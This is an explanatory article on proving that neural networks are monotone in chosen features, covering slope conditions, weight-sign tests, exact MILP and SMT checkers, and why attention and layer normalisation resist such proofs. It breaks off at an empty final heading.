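# Certifying monotonicity of neural networks from their parameters

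## What does it mean to certify that a network is monotone?

Certifying that a neural network is monotone means proving that its output never moves in the wrong direction when a chosen input increases. In the usual example, a lender uses a network to score credit applicants and expects that a higher income, with everything else unchanged, will not lower the score. A certificate proves this from the network's parameters for every input in a stated region, including applicants who appear in no dataset.

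A feedforward network takes a list of numbers, called features (income, debts, years in the current job), and passes them through layers of units. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a number called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the result. In much of the work on verification, that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, t), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. A unit is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise. The weights and biases are the parameters, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. Income may raise the score through one unit and lower it through another, and which effect is larger can change from applicant to applicant.

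Ordinary training therefore often produces networks that are not monotone, even when the true relationship is monotone. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) searched for violations in the best ReLU networks they could train on four standard datasets. In a car dataset, where fuel economy should fall as weight, engine displacement and horsepower rise, up to half of the data points could be paired with another input that violated this rule. The highest share on any of the four datasets was 98%.

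*Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) argues that a credit model that breaks the monotonicity rule is inadmissible however well it predicts, so the rule must hold exactly for every input, not just on average over a validation set. *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks* (Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, 2024) links this requirement in Europe to the Capital Requirements Regulation, which expects banks' internal rating models to produce plausible and intuitive estimates. The paper adds that lenders often reject neural networks because nobody can tell whether they comply.

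### The definition and the slope condition

Write an input as x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and give each feature a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. The inputs that respect all the limits form a box. A network f is monotone in feature i on that box if

f(x + δeᵢ) ≥ f(x)

for every x in the box and every δ > 0 that keeps the raised input inside it. Here eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere, so only feature i moves. The inequality is not strict: a score that ignores income altogether is monotone in income. A rule that runs the other way, such as "more debt never raises the score", takes the same form once −f replaces f.

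Partial monotonicity requires this only for a listed set of features. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) defines it by raising all the listed features together. This is equivalent to raising them one at a time, because any joint increase can be split into single-feature steps. Sivaraman and colleagues use this equivalence to reduce the question to a search for two inputs that differ only in one listed feature, where the input with the higher value has the lower output. The network is monotone in the listed features exactly when no such counterexample exists.

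The phrase "with the others fixed" is essential. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) calls this usual notion weak monotonicity and distinguishes it from strong monotonicity, which lets the other features change in any way. Strong monotonicity in income would be far too demanding for a loan score, because two applicants with equal incomes would have to receive equal scores, whatever their debts. The score could then depend only on income.

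Checking pairs directly means searching over two inputs at once. Slopes give an equivalent condition at a single input. As Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs*, note, a ReLU network computes a continuous function made of finitely many flat (affine) pieces. Move along one feature with the rest fixed, and the output traces a chain of straight segments. If no segment slopes down, the output cannot fall between any two points of the chain; if one does, its two ends are a counterexample pair. So f is monotone in feature i on the box if and only if

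∂f/∂xᵢ ≥ 0

wherever that partial derivative exists. At the kinks, where two segments with different slopes meet, there is no derivative, and none is necessary: the function is continuous, so it cannot drop there. Alif and Afrin (2026), in *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation*, state the condition for almost every point of the box, which comes to the same thing. Polo-Molina and colleagues write it with a strict inequality, which suits their method but asks for more than monotonicity, since it excludes every network with a flat stretch.

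### Two small networks

Two networks with one input and two hidden units show how much can turn on the biases:

A(x) = ReLU(2x − 4) − ReLU(x)

B(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 1)

In both networks, the first unit multiplies the input by 2, the second multiplies it by 1, and the output is the first unit minus the second. Only the biases differ. They are −4 and 0 in A, and 0 and −1 in B. The first unit contributes 2 to the slope when it is on, the second contributes −1 when it is on, and a unit that is off contributes nothing.

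| Network | Range of x | First unit | Second unit | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | below 0 | off | off | 0 |
| A | 0 to 2 | off | on | −1 |
| A | above 2 | on | on | 1 |
| B | below 0 | off | off | 0 |
| B | 0 to 1 | on | off | 2 |
| B | above 1 | on | on | 1 |

A is not monotone. If x is income measured from some reference level, an applicant at 0 gets a score of 0 and an applicant at 2 gets −2, so those two inputs are a counterexample. B is monotone for every x, even though, like A, it has a unit that lowers the score as income rises. That unit activates at x = 1, where the other unit is already active and raises the score faster than the first lowers it.

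Some authors, including Zimmermann and Loho (2026) in *Hidden Monotonicity* and Bakaev and colleagues, reserve "monotone network" for a network whose weights are all non-negative. B computes a monotone function but is not a monotone network in that sense, because its output weight on the second unit is −1.

### Testing, penalising, proving, building

Four different activities go by the name of making sure that a model is monotone, and only two of them end in a certificate.

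Testing looks for violations at particular inputs. Suppose a lender's records contain incomes of −1, 4, 5 and 6. At these incomes A outputs 0, 0, 1 and 2, which never decrease, and its slopes are 0, 1, 1 and 1, none of which is negative. No test of outputs or slopes on these records will find the violation between 0 and 2. Training on monotone data doesn't guarantee a monotone model either. Sharma and Wehrheim give a table of five loan decisions that is monotone in the length of the applicant's contract, and a decision tree that reproduces all five. The tree nevertheless offers a high loan to a childless applicant with an income of 30 and a contract length of 9, but only a medium loan when the contract length is 10.

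With more features, the obvious plots can also mislead. Liu and colleagues trained a network on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records from Florida, with four monotone features out of thirteen. They took one person's record and varied each of the four features in turn, and every plot rose. But a second input, no higher in any of the four features and identical in the rest, had a higher predicted risk. If we move from that input to the person's record one feature at a time, at least one step must lower the predicted risk. The two ends of that step are a counterexample pair, and none of the plots covered it.

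A test of whether a score is monotone in income needs to compare applicants who differ only in income. Random pairs of applicants differ in other features too, so the fraction in which the applicant with the higher income has the lower score measures how well the score tracks income across the population, rather than whether it is monotone. Alif and Afrin show that for f = ax₁ + bx₂, with independent features and a > 0, this "violation rate" approaches one half as b grows relative to a, even though f is strictly increasing in x₁.

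A penalty discourages violations during training. It typically takes the slope in each monotone feature at a sample of points, squares it where it is negative, and adds the average to the training loss. Liu and colleagues draw 1,024 fresh points from the box at each step. Alif and Afrin carried out 1,320 training runs on six tabular tasks, mostly in a federated setting, where several parties train one model without pooling their data. Without a penalty, the models broke at least one rule on 7% to 87% of the box, depending on the task. Their strongest penalty method, which also searches for counterexamples between rounds of training, brought the share below 0.2% for each model at 95% confidence.

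That last figure measures the volume of violations, and a network with even a small volume of violations is not monotone. On the box from −1,000 to 1,000, A's faulty stretch fills 0.1% of the box, and 1,000 points drawn at random all miss it about 37% of the time. Alif and Afrin's bound for 2,000 clean samples is that violations fill at most 0.15% of the box, which A satisfies. When they looked for violations in the networks trained with their strongest method, they found genuine ones for 63% of the rules they checked. The slopes in the wrong direction were 0.10 to 0.19 in log-odds per standardised unit of the feature, which is not tiny. Penalties are a good way to get a nearly monotone network, but they don't prove that it is monotone.

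Proving means checking whether a trained network meets the slope condition everywhere on the box. Liu and colleagues do this by computing the network's smallest slope on the box with a mixed integer linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers). If the minimum is zero or more, the network is certified. They train the network with a penalty and then check it. If the check fails, they multiply the weight of the penalty by ten and train again.

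A designer can avoid having to check each trained network by restricting the signs of the weights so that the network is monotone whatever values training gives them. The proof is then a short argument about the architecture that covers every network of that design. In their experiments, Alif and Afrin certified networks of this kind but no unconstrained network on any rule, whether or not it was trained with a penalty. However, they allowed only 30 seconds per rule for the main search and say that larger budgets or tighter bounds might change the result.

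### What the proof takes as given

A certificate comes from the parameters in that its proof uses no data. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) formulates monotonicity as a yes-or-no problem with three inputs: the network, a region described by linear inequalities, and the feature to raise. Anyone who has the weights and biases can run the check, which is useful to an auditor who is not allowed to see customers' records.

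Someone still has to choose the region and the features, and the result depends on that choice. A is monotone on the box from 2 to 10, so a checker can correctly certify it there, but not if the box extends down to 1. B passes on any box. If a lender chooses too small a box, the certificate doesn't cover the applicants outside it. If the box is very large, a network may fail because of combinations of features that no applicant will ever have.

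The limits often come from data. Alif and Afrin used the smallest and largest values in the training records, though they recommend published ranges where these exist, partly because an exact maximum can identify a person. They also measured violations on a smaller box that spans the 1st to 99th percentiles of each numeric feature. The unconstrained networks still broke the rules on 4% to 85% of this box, so extreme values were not the main cause of the violations.

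Choosing which features should be monotone takes knowledge of the subject. On the Adult census data, where the task is to predict income, Alif and Afrin required monotonicity in education, weekly hours and capital gains but left age out, because income does not consistently rise or fall with age. A network could still be certified monotone in age, and the proof would be correct even though the rule is wrong.

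### Sound and complete checkers

A checker is a program that takes the network, the box and the features and returns a verdict. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) allows three verdicts: true, false and unknown. A checker is sound if the property holds whenever the verdict is true. It is complete if the verdict is true whenever the property holds. A sound checker will never certify A on a box from −1 to 3, and a complete one will always certify B.

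It is trivial to get soundness alone by returning "unknown" for every network, or completeness alone by returning "true" for every network. A guarantee requires soundness, because an unsound checker may certify A, while an incomplete one only leaves some monotone networks without a certificate. Soundness here applies to the network as a mathematical function in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues show that the rounded computation on a real machine can behave differently.

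The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) sets a stricter standard for completeness, under which a method must never return "unknown" and must report only real violations. Whether a method meets this standard depends on how it treats the ReLU units. *FAME* (2026), a paper on formally verified explanations, notes that exact solvers, such as those for mixed integer programs, are complete. Methods that compute outer bounds on each unit's behavior are sound but incomplete, because the bounds may be too loose to prove a property that holds.

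Completeness also assumes unlimited time. Alif and Afrin built an exact checker of the first kind, but in preliminary runs it failed to finish within 90 seconds per rule even on problems with 80 on-or-off variables. They switched to a method that splits the box into smaller ones and bounds the slope on each. This method ran out of time without reaching a verdict on the 37% of rules for which their strongest penalised networks had shown no counterexample. Those networks may be monotone in the features concerned, or they may have a fault like A's in a part of the box that neither search reached.

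## When do the signs of the weights settle the matter?

Some networks need no search at all, because the signs of their weights already rule out a falling output. To see why, follow a change in one feature through a network with a single hidden layer,

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) + c,

where σ is the activation, wⱼᵢ is the weight from feature i to hidden unit j, and aⱼ is the weight from unit j to the output. The chain rule gives

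∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼ wⱼᵢ σ′(wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

Each term corresponds to one route from the feature to the output, through unit j. The term is the product of the weights along that route, aⱼwⱼᵢ, called the path product, times the slope of the activation at that unit. The slope cannot be negative if σ never decreases. For ReLU, the slope is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so the derivative is the sum of the path products through the units that are on.

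Extra layers make the routes longer but leave the form alone:

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σ over paths from i of (path product) × (product of the activation slopes along the path).

The input affects only the slopes, so if no path from feature i is negative, every term is zero or more at every input, and the network is monotone in that feature. The proof doesn't require inputs to lie in a box, and paths from features that need not be monotone can have either sign.

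The simplest way to meet the condition is to make every weight non-negative. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (Cooper, Nadali and colleagues, 2026) proves this case without derivatives: a sum with non-negative weights cannot fall when its inputs rise, a non-decreasing activation preserves the order, and a composition of monotone functions is monotone. This proof also covers activations with jumps. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses the same condition to train networks of 20 hidden units whose outputs help prove that a control system stays out of unsafe states.

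The path condition is looser than that. The function −ReLU(−x) has two negative weights but only one path, whose product is 1, and it rises up to x = 0 and then stays flat. In a network that passes the test, a hidden unit with a path to the output cannot receive both positive and negative paths from the monotone features, because one of them would continue into a negative path to the output. So each such unit that these features reach either rises as they rise and pushes the output up, or falls as they rise and pulls the output down.

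Wendin, Larsson and Altafini (2025), in *Computing frustration and near-monotonicity in deep neural networks*, describe this sorting with a concept from the physics of disordered magnets. They call a network structurally balanced if its features, units and outputs split into two groups, with positive weights inside each group and negative weights between them. They prove that balance makes the output monotone in every feature, rising with features in its own group and falling with the rest. Balance is not necessary for monotonicity, as B will show.

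All of this requires an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, the logistic sigmoid or tanh. GELU, which is common in language models, decreases over some negative inputs. For example, the output of a single GELU unit with a weight of 1 falls from about −0.05 to −0.17 as its input rises from −2 to −0.75.

### Two matrix products

Listing the paths is hopeless in a deep network. Five hidden layers of 100 units each give ten billion paths from every feature. Fortunately, matrix multiplication adds them up. Let W₁, …, W_L be the weight matrices from input to output, and multiply them twice, once as they stand and once with every entry replaced by its absolute value:

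S = W_L ⋯ W₁

P = |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|

With a single output, S and P have one entry per feature. Sᵢ is the sum of the path products from feature i, and Pᵢ is the sum of their sizes. A positive path adds the same amount to both. A negative path of size r adds −r to S and r to P. Therefore

Pᵢ − Sᵢ = 2 × (total size of the negative paths from feature i),

and no path from feature i is negative exactly when Sᵢ = Pᵢ. If Sᵢ = −Pᵢ, no path is positive and the output never rises with the feature. Starting the multiplication from the output end keeps the running result to a single row, so each product uses every weight once. For the five-layer network with 20 features, that is about 42,000 multiplications per product.

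When the test fails, the difference still bounds the damage. In a ReLU network, the worst conceivable case has every negative path on and every positive path off, so

∂f/∂xᵢ ≥ −(Pᵢ − Sᵢ)/2.

Raising the feature by r can therefore lower the output by at most r(Pᵢ − Sᵢ)/2. *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026), a paper on models of biological cells, shows that this bound shrinks by a factor of four for each hidden layer when the activation is the logistic sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds 1/4.

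Rounding can make the test fail on a computer. When a negative path of size 10⁻²⁰ is added to a path of size 1, ordinary rounding drops the negative path, and S and P come out equal when they are not. Replacing each weight by its sign (1, 0 or −1) and multiplying in whole numbers avoids rounding. P then counts the paths with no zero weight, and (P − S)/2 counts the negative ones.

### A slip about two-layer networks

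Liu and colleagues call this kind of check "sign verification" and state the path condition correctly. For the two-layer network f = W₂ReLU(W₁x), however, they wrongly say that non-negative entries in W₂W₁ are enough, on the grounds that each entry is the product of the weights along a path. Each entry is a *sum* of such products, one for every hidden unit, so a large positive product can outweigh a negative one and leave the entry non-negative. The matrix W₂W₁ is S, which is of little use here without P.

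Network A is a counterexample. Its path products are 2 and −1, so W₂W₁ = 2 − 1 = 1, yet its output falls between x = 0 and x = 2. Liu and colleagues write their formula without biases, but the claim is also false for networks without them. The network 2ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has no biases, and its W₂W₁ is also 2 − 1 = 1, but its output falls from 1 at x = −1 to 0 at x = 0.

W₂W₁ gives the slope wherever all the hidden units are on. In A, they are all on above 2, where the slope is 1. The mistake does not affect the paper's certificates, which come from a mixed integer linear program rather than from this shortcut.

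### What the biases decide

A and B have the same weights, so they have the same path products, 2 and −1, and the same S and P. The test gives both the same bound on the slope.

| Network | S | P | Bound on the slope | Smallest actual slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ReLU(2x − 4) − ReLU(x) | 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| B: ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 2ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
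| −ReLU(−x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bound is exact for A because only the negative path is active between 0 and 2. B's biases prevent that path from being active alone, but A and B can't be told apart by their weights. A sound checker that uses only the weights can't certify A, so it can't certify B either.

For ReLU networks on a bounded box, no rule that uses only the weights can do better than S = P. If some path from feature i is negative, we can choose biases high enough to keep every unit along that path always on, and biases low enough to keep all other units always off. We can do this layer by layer because bounded inputs produce bounded sums. The slope in feature i is then the product of the weights along that path, which is negative. So S = P in a feature exactly when the network is monotone in it *for every choice of biases*, and any certificate for a network like B has to use the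 biases.

A certificate based on the signs of the weights does not depend on the biases, so further training that changes only the biases cannot break it. Deleting connections or storing the weights at lower precision cannot break it either, as long as no weight switches between positive and negative. Rounding during the computation also preserves monotonicity if the machine adds the terms in the same order each time, because rounding never makes the smaller of two numbers the larger.

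Changing the activation can also change whether the weights alone guarantee monotonicity. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small positive number instead of replacing them with zero, so a positive path never switches off completely. With a multiplier of ½, A's positive path would add at least 1 to the slope and its negative path would subtract at most 1, so A would be monotone whatever its biases. The usual multiplier is nearer 0.01, which is far too small to guarantee this.

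### How often the test fails

Networks that are monotone without passing the sign test turn up in practice. Liu and colleagues counted the paths in four networks that they had trained with a penalty and then certified:

| Paths | Negative paths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 42,972 | 43% |
| 50,000 | 21,344 | 43% |
| 400 | 113 | 28% |
| 160 | 47 | 29% |

Every one of these networks is monotone in the required features, yet the sign test would reject them all. Liu and colleagues take the counts as evidence that their method searches a richer set of monotone functions than sign constraints allow. That seems right, but the counts don't measure the size of the negative paths, many of which could be tiny. Networks with consistent signs might also have fitted the same data about as well.

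Networks trained without regard to monotonicity are far from passing this test. Wendin and colleagues examined seven image classifiers, including versions of AlexNet and GoogLeNet. For each one, they looked for the split into two groups that leaves the smallest share of the total weight with the wrong sign, which they call the frustration. It is 0 for a balanced network and about 0.5 for one with random weights, and it was around 0.4 for the trained classifiers. Finding the true minimum is computationally hard, so they used a search that may overestimate it somewhat. Shuffling the trained weights raised the frustration in every network, so training seems to make the signs more consistent, but not nearly enough to prove monotonicity. Image classifiers don't need to be monotone in their pixels, but the result suggests that consistent signs will not appear by accident.

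The bound also gets worse with depth. Suppose each hidden layer has 100 units, every weight has size 0.1, and half the paths are negative. With two hidden layers there are 10,000 paths of size 0.001 from each feature, so P is 10 and the bound is −5. With four hidden layers, P is 1,000 and the bound is −500. The true slopes may be far from these bounds, partly because positive and negative paths share units, and switching off a unit switches off every path through it.

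### Why attention and layer normalisation do not fit

The path argument also applies to many layers other than the plain kind. A convolution is a weighted sum that uses the same weights in many places. Max pooling passes on the largest of its inputs, so its slopes are 0 or 1. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, contributes paths with a weight of 1. After training, batch normalisation shifts and scales each unit by stored numbers.

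The signs of the weights cannot guarantee that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, is monotonic, because transformers use layer normalisation and softmax attention. Both operations hold a total fixed, so when one of their outputs rises, another has to fall, whatever the signs of the weights.

Layer normalisation, in the form that Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026), in *KiteNorm*, set out, takes a vector of d numbers, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then scales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. Before that last step the entries always add up to zero. Take the vector (0, 1, 2), which becomes (−1.22, 0, 1.22). If the last entry rises to 5, the result is (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). The middle output has fallen and the first has risen, although neither of their inputs changed. Written out entry by entry, the derivative in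 *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) shows when each happens. For two different positions i and j, with standard deviation s and normalised entries zᵢ and zⱼ, it is

∂zᵢ/∂vⱼ = −(1 + zᵢzⱼ)/(d·s).

This is negative unless zᵢzⱼ is below −1, so its sign depends on the input and can't be determined from the weights alone. Wendin and colleagues had a milder form of this problem with an older normalisation layer, where the cross-effects can be negative but are usually tiny, and they treated them as zero. That is reasonable for estimating how close a network is to monotone, but a proof has to account for them.

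Attention computes a weighted average. Each item in a sequence gets a score, the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights pⱼ that add up to 1, and the output is y = Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ, where the values vⱼ also come from the items. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, gives the derivative of the softmax as Diag(p) − ppᵀ. Its entries off the diagonal are −pᵢpⱼ, so raising one item's score always takes weight from the others. The effect on a one-number output is

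∂y/∂(score j) = pⱼ(vⱼ − y).

More attention to an item raises the output if the item's value is above the current average and lowers it if the value is below.

Softmax attention can fail to be monotone even when no number involved is negative. If two items are 0 and 2, and each serves as its own score and its own value, the output is 1.76. Raising the first item from 0 to 1 lowers the output to 1.73. The item's higher value alone would raise the average, but its higher score draws attention away from the larger item. Emadi calls these two effects the value pathway and the attention-weight pathway. Checking the signs of the parameters can handle the value pathway, because attention weights are never negative, but it fails on the attention-weight pathway. The same problem appears in higher dimensions, in the derivative of an attention head with respect to its query (the vector that it compares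 with each item to get the scores). *Echo* (2026), a paper on associative recall, gives a formula for this derivative that contains the matrices of keys and values, which the network computes afresh from each input.

Replacing the softmax removes only part of the difficulty. *Better Models, Faster Training* applies a sigmoid to each score separately, so raising one score doesn't change the other attention weights. But attention still multiplies attention weights by values and queries by keys, and the slope of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, which may be negative. The gated feed-forward blocks that Trochelmann and colleagues use, following what they call recent industry practice, also multiply two signals. Requiring queries, keys and values to be non-negative and non-decreasing in the features would make sigmoid attention monotone, because products of such quantities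 are also non-decreasing, but it would heavily restrict a language model.

A transformer can still be monotone in some feature, but the proof has to come from something other than the signs of its weights. Cooper and colleagues, for example, build their "monotone language models" by constraining the feed-forward parts of T5-small, which hold about 24 million of its roughly 60 million parameters. They leave attention and normalisation unconstrained, and their definition explicitly stops short of claiming that the whole model is monotone.

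## How can any trained ReLU network be checked exactly?

Network B is monotone, but no test of its weights alone can prove it. An exact check also has to use the biases, because they determine which units can be on at the same time. Two papers from 2020 showed how to do such a check for ordinary trained ReLU networks. Liu and colleagues look for the smallest slope anywhere on the box, while Sivaraman and colleagues look for a pair of inputs that violates monotonicity.

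### Finding the smallest slope

In a network with one hidden layer, write zⱼ = 1 if hidden unit j is on and zⱼ = 0 if it is off. The slope in feature i is then

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼᵢzⱼ.

The path products aⱼwⱼᵢ are fixed numbers, so the slope is a linear function of the z's. We can't choose the z's freely, though, because the input x determines all of them. Liu and colleagues express this with two linear inequalities per unit. Let sⱼ = wⱼ·x + bⱼ be the unit's sum before the ReLU, and let Lⱼ < 0 and Uⱼ > 0 be its smallest and largest values on the box. Then

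sⱼ ≤ Uⱼzⱼ,  sⱼ ≥ Lⱼ(1 − zⱼ),  zⱼ = 0 or 1.

If the sum is positive, zⱼ = 0 would break the first inequality, so zⱼ must be 1. If the sum is negative, zⱼ = 1 would break the second, so zⱼ must be 0.

The limits are easy to compute. The sum is largest when each feature with a positive weight is at its upper limit and each feature with a negative weight is at its lower limit. A unit whose sum never changes sign on the box needs no variable. On the box from 2 to 10, for example, both of B's units are always on, so the slope is 2 − 1 = 1 and no search is needed.

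Minimising the slope under these inequalities is a mixed integer linear program (MILP), for which ready-made solvers exist. A minimum of zero or more certifies monotonicity. If the minimum is negative, the solver returns an input where it occurs, and two points close to that input normally form a counterexample pair.

The computed minimum can be too low when a sum is exactly zero, because both values of zⱼ then satisfy the inequalities. It can't be too high, so certificates remain sound, but the program may fail to certify a monotone network. For example, 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) equals ReLU(x), which is monotone, but at x = 0 the inequalities allow the first unit to be off and the second on, and the program returns −1. Networks without biases are the worst case, because all their sums are zero when every feature is zero. If the box includes that point, the program returns the same bound that the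 signs of the weights already gave. Ties should be rare in networks with trained biases. Alif and Afrin move each counterexample into the interior of its flat piece and recompute the slope there.

Liu and colleagues extend the method to smooth activations by dividing the range of possible sums into intervals and bounding the activation's slope on each one. The check is still sound, and using more intervals makes it more precise but adds variables.

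### Network B, worked through

Take B(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 1) on the box from −1 to 3. The first unit's sum runs from −2 to 6 and the second's from −2 to 2, so the program is to minimise 2z₁ − z₂ subject to

2x ≤ 6z₁,  2x ≥ −2(1 − z₁),
x − 1 ≤ 2z₂,  x − 1 ≥ −2(1 − z₂).

There are four combinations of on and off:

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to 0 | 0 |
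| on | off | 0 to 1 | 2 |
| on | on | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| off | on | none | would be −1 |

The last combination cannot occur because it requires x ≤ 0 for the first unit and x ≥ 1 for the second. The minimum over the other three is 0, so B is certified. For A on the same box, the first unit is off and the second is on everywhere between 0 and 2, so the program returns −1 and an input from that interval.

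Solvers don't usually list all the combinations, since 100 units would give 2¹⁰⁰ of them. They start from the linear relaxation, which lets each z take any value between 0 and 1 and is quick to solve. For B, the relaxation's minimum is −0.5, reached at x = 0, where the inequalities allow z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0.5, so the second unit counts as half on. This bound is better than the sign bound of −1, but it doesn't prove that B is monotone.

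The solver then splits the problem on z₁, a procedure known as branch and bound. With z₁ = 1, the slope is at least 2 − 1 = 1, so that case is finished. With z₁ = 0, x is at most 0 and the bound is still −0.5, so the solver splits again on z₂. Setting z₂ = 0 gives a slope of 0, and z₂ = 1 contradicts x ≤ 0. The lower bound on the slope has risen from −0.5 to 0, which completes the proof.

The amount of splitting a solver must do depends partly on the box. If B's box runs from −1,000 to 1,000, the relaxation gives −0.999, which is barely better than the sign bound, although the exact answer is still 0.

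A solver can stop early and still produce a certificate. As it runs, it keeps a lower bound on the slope and the lowest slope it has found so far. If the lower bound has reached zero, the network is monotone, even if the solver hasn't found the exact minimum. If the bound is still negative and the solver has found no violation, the verdict should be "unknown". A reviewer of the paper by Liu and colleagues objected that stopping early leaves no guarantee even when no violation has been found, which is true in this second case.

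### Deeper networks

A second hidden layer makes the slope nonlinear in the z's. A path contributes only if both of its units are on, so its term contains a product of two z's, or of K z's in a network with K hidden layers. Liu and colleagues consider replacing each product with a new variable but reject the idea because there is one product for every path. Three hidden layers of 20 units give 8,000 products, which they say is too many for solvers to handle in an hour.

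A more economical encoding follows the slope through the network layer by layer. Let g be the slope of a unit's sum with respect to the feature, with known limits G⁻ and G⁺. After the ReLU, the slope is p = zg, and four linear inequalities describe this product exactly:

G⁻z ≤ p ≤ G⁺z,  g − G⁺(1 − z) ≤ p ≤ g − G⁻(1 − z).

If z = 0 they force p to be 0, and if z = 1 they force p to equal g. The three-layer network now needs 60 on-or-off variables instead of 8,000. Alif and Afrin's exact checker uses an encoding of this kind, which works for any depth, but it ran out of time even with 80 such variables. Nearly every unit in their networks could be on in some parts of the box and off in others. The fallback was to split the box into smaller ones. On average, this proved that penalised networks were monotone on 25% of the box's volume, compared with 15% for networks trained without a penalty.

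*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) presents a third exact method. Its algorithm visits each of the network's linear regions in the box and checks the sign of the slope there. B has three such regions, with slopes 0, 2 and 1. The method also shows where a network violates monotonicity, which a single minimum does not, but large networks can have an enormous number of regions to visit.

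### Splitting a network into two-layer blocks

Liu and colleagues avoid the products by cutting a deep network into two-layer blocks and checking each one separately. A composition of monotone functions is monotone, so the whole network is monotone if every block is. Inside a block, the slope is again a sum over the units that are on, so the program for one hidden layer applies. The output limits of one block give the box for the next. One-layer blocks would be simpler, but the check would then depend only on the signs of the weights. Two layers is the smallest block size at which the biases can affect the result.

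This is sound but not complete. Suppose that, for x ≥ 0, the first block outputs 2x and x, and the second block subtracts the second number from the first. The network's output is x, which is monotone, but the second block fails its check because its output falls when its second input rises and the first stays fixed. That never happens in the network, since both inputs always rise together, but checking the second block alone doesn't take this into account.

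Liu and colleagues train the network to pass the check by penalising negative slopes in each block separately, which favours networks whose blocks are all monotone. To let other features act in either direction, they constrain only half of the units in every second layer and cut all connections from the monotone features to the other half. The paper presents its method as free of constraints on the weights, but the deep version fixes some of them at zero.

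Checking a two-layer network with 100 units in the first layer took less than 4 seconds on a machine with 48 cores and 192 GB of memory, averaged over three networks trained on the COMPAS data. Liu and colleagues consider it impractical to solve the problem exactly with around 1,000 on-or-off variables. The check adds no computation to later predictions.

Differences in the checks and the training help explain the contrast with Alif and Afrin's timeouts. Their checker handled both hidden layers at once, with products in the slope, and they had not trained the networks to pass. Liu and colleagues checked one hidden layer at a time in networks trained to pass the check.

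### Training until the check passes

Liu and colleagues start their loop of training and checking with a penalty weight of 1. When the tenfold increases make the weight so large that training fails, they lower the learning rate until it succeeds.

A larger weight should help because the penalty uses a new sample of points at every step. A small region of negative slope that one sample misses will probably turn up in a later one, and a larger weight then penalizes it more heavily. One reviewer pointed out that if the sample stayed the same throughout, a network could have no negative slopes at any of the sampled points and still fail the check. Its penalty would be zero whatever the weight, so retraining could lead straight back to the same network.

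Even so, the networks' smallest slope tended to end up just below zero. The plain penalty vanishes once a slope reaches zero, so it does not push the slope any higher. Liu and colleagues therefore add a small margin b. Their printed formula, max(b, −slope)², would not have the intended effect, because it is constant for every slope above −b and so does not push slightly negative slopes up. Presumably they mean max(0, b − slope)², which pushes every slope below b up toward b.

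The method doesn't guarantee that the loop will end, which two reviewers asked about. A monotone network always exists, since a network that ignores the monotone features has a slope of zero in each of them, but training may not find one that passes the check. Liu and colleagues plot the smallest slope against the penalty weight for two networks, and in both the slope generally rises as the weight goes from 1 to 10,000.

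Alif and Afrin's results suggest that a large penalty weight alone may not be enough. They trained one group of networks with a penalty at random points in the box, mostly weighted 300 or 1,000, and still found genuine counterexamples for 71% of the rules. However, they used no margin and did not check and retrain.

### Searching for a counterexample pair

Sivaraman and colleagues work with outputs instead of slopes. Their tool, COMET, uses a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which decides whether a set of logical conditions and linear inequalities can all hold at once. Each ReLU becomes two conditions: if the sum is positive, the output equals the sum, and otherwise the output is zero. To look for a violation, they describe the network twice, once for input x and once for input x′, and require that

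xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ,  xₖ = x′ₖ for every other feature k,  f(x) > f(x′).

If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, they form a counterexample pair. If it proves that no such values exist, the network is monotone in feature i on the box. Such problems are decidable, so the solver always reaches the right answer given enough time. A deep network's outputs, unlike its slope, involve no products of on-or-off variables, so depth needs no special treatment. However, the search has two copies of every unit.

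The second copy makes the search slow. In a network trained on the fuel-economy data, finding the pair with the largest drop in a single feature took 48 minutes. Finding just any pair is easier, but Sivaraman and colleagues considered the general search too slow to repeat during training and worried that it would return unrealistic inputs.

COMET therefore fixes one of the two inputs. For each training example x, it searches lower values of the monotone features for the one whose output is furthest above f(x), and higher values for the one whose output is furthest below f(x). It adds both counterexamples to the next round of training. Because they have no true labels, COMET assigns the example and its counterexamples the average of their predictions in regression, and gives the counterexamples the example's own label in classification. It searches afresh for each batch in every epoch so that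 old counterexamples don't distort the network after it has changed.

This retraining reduced the number of counterexamples on test data by 62% on average. In some cases it removed all of them, but usually it did not, and it does not certify that the network is monotonic.

### Correcting predictions at run time

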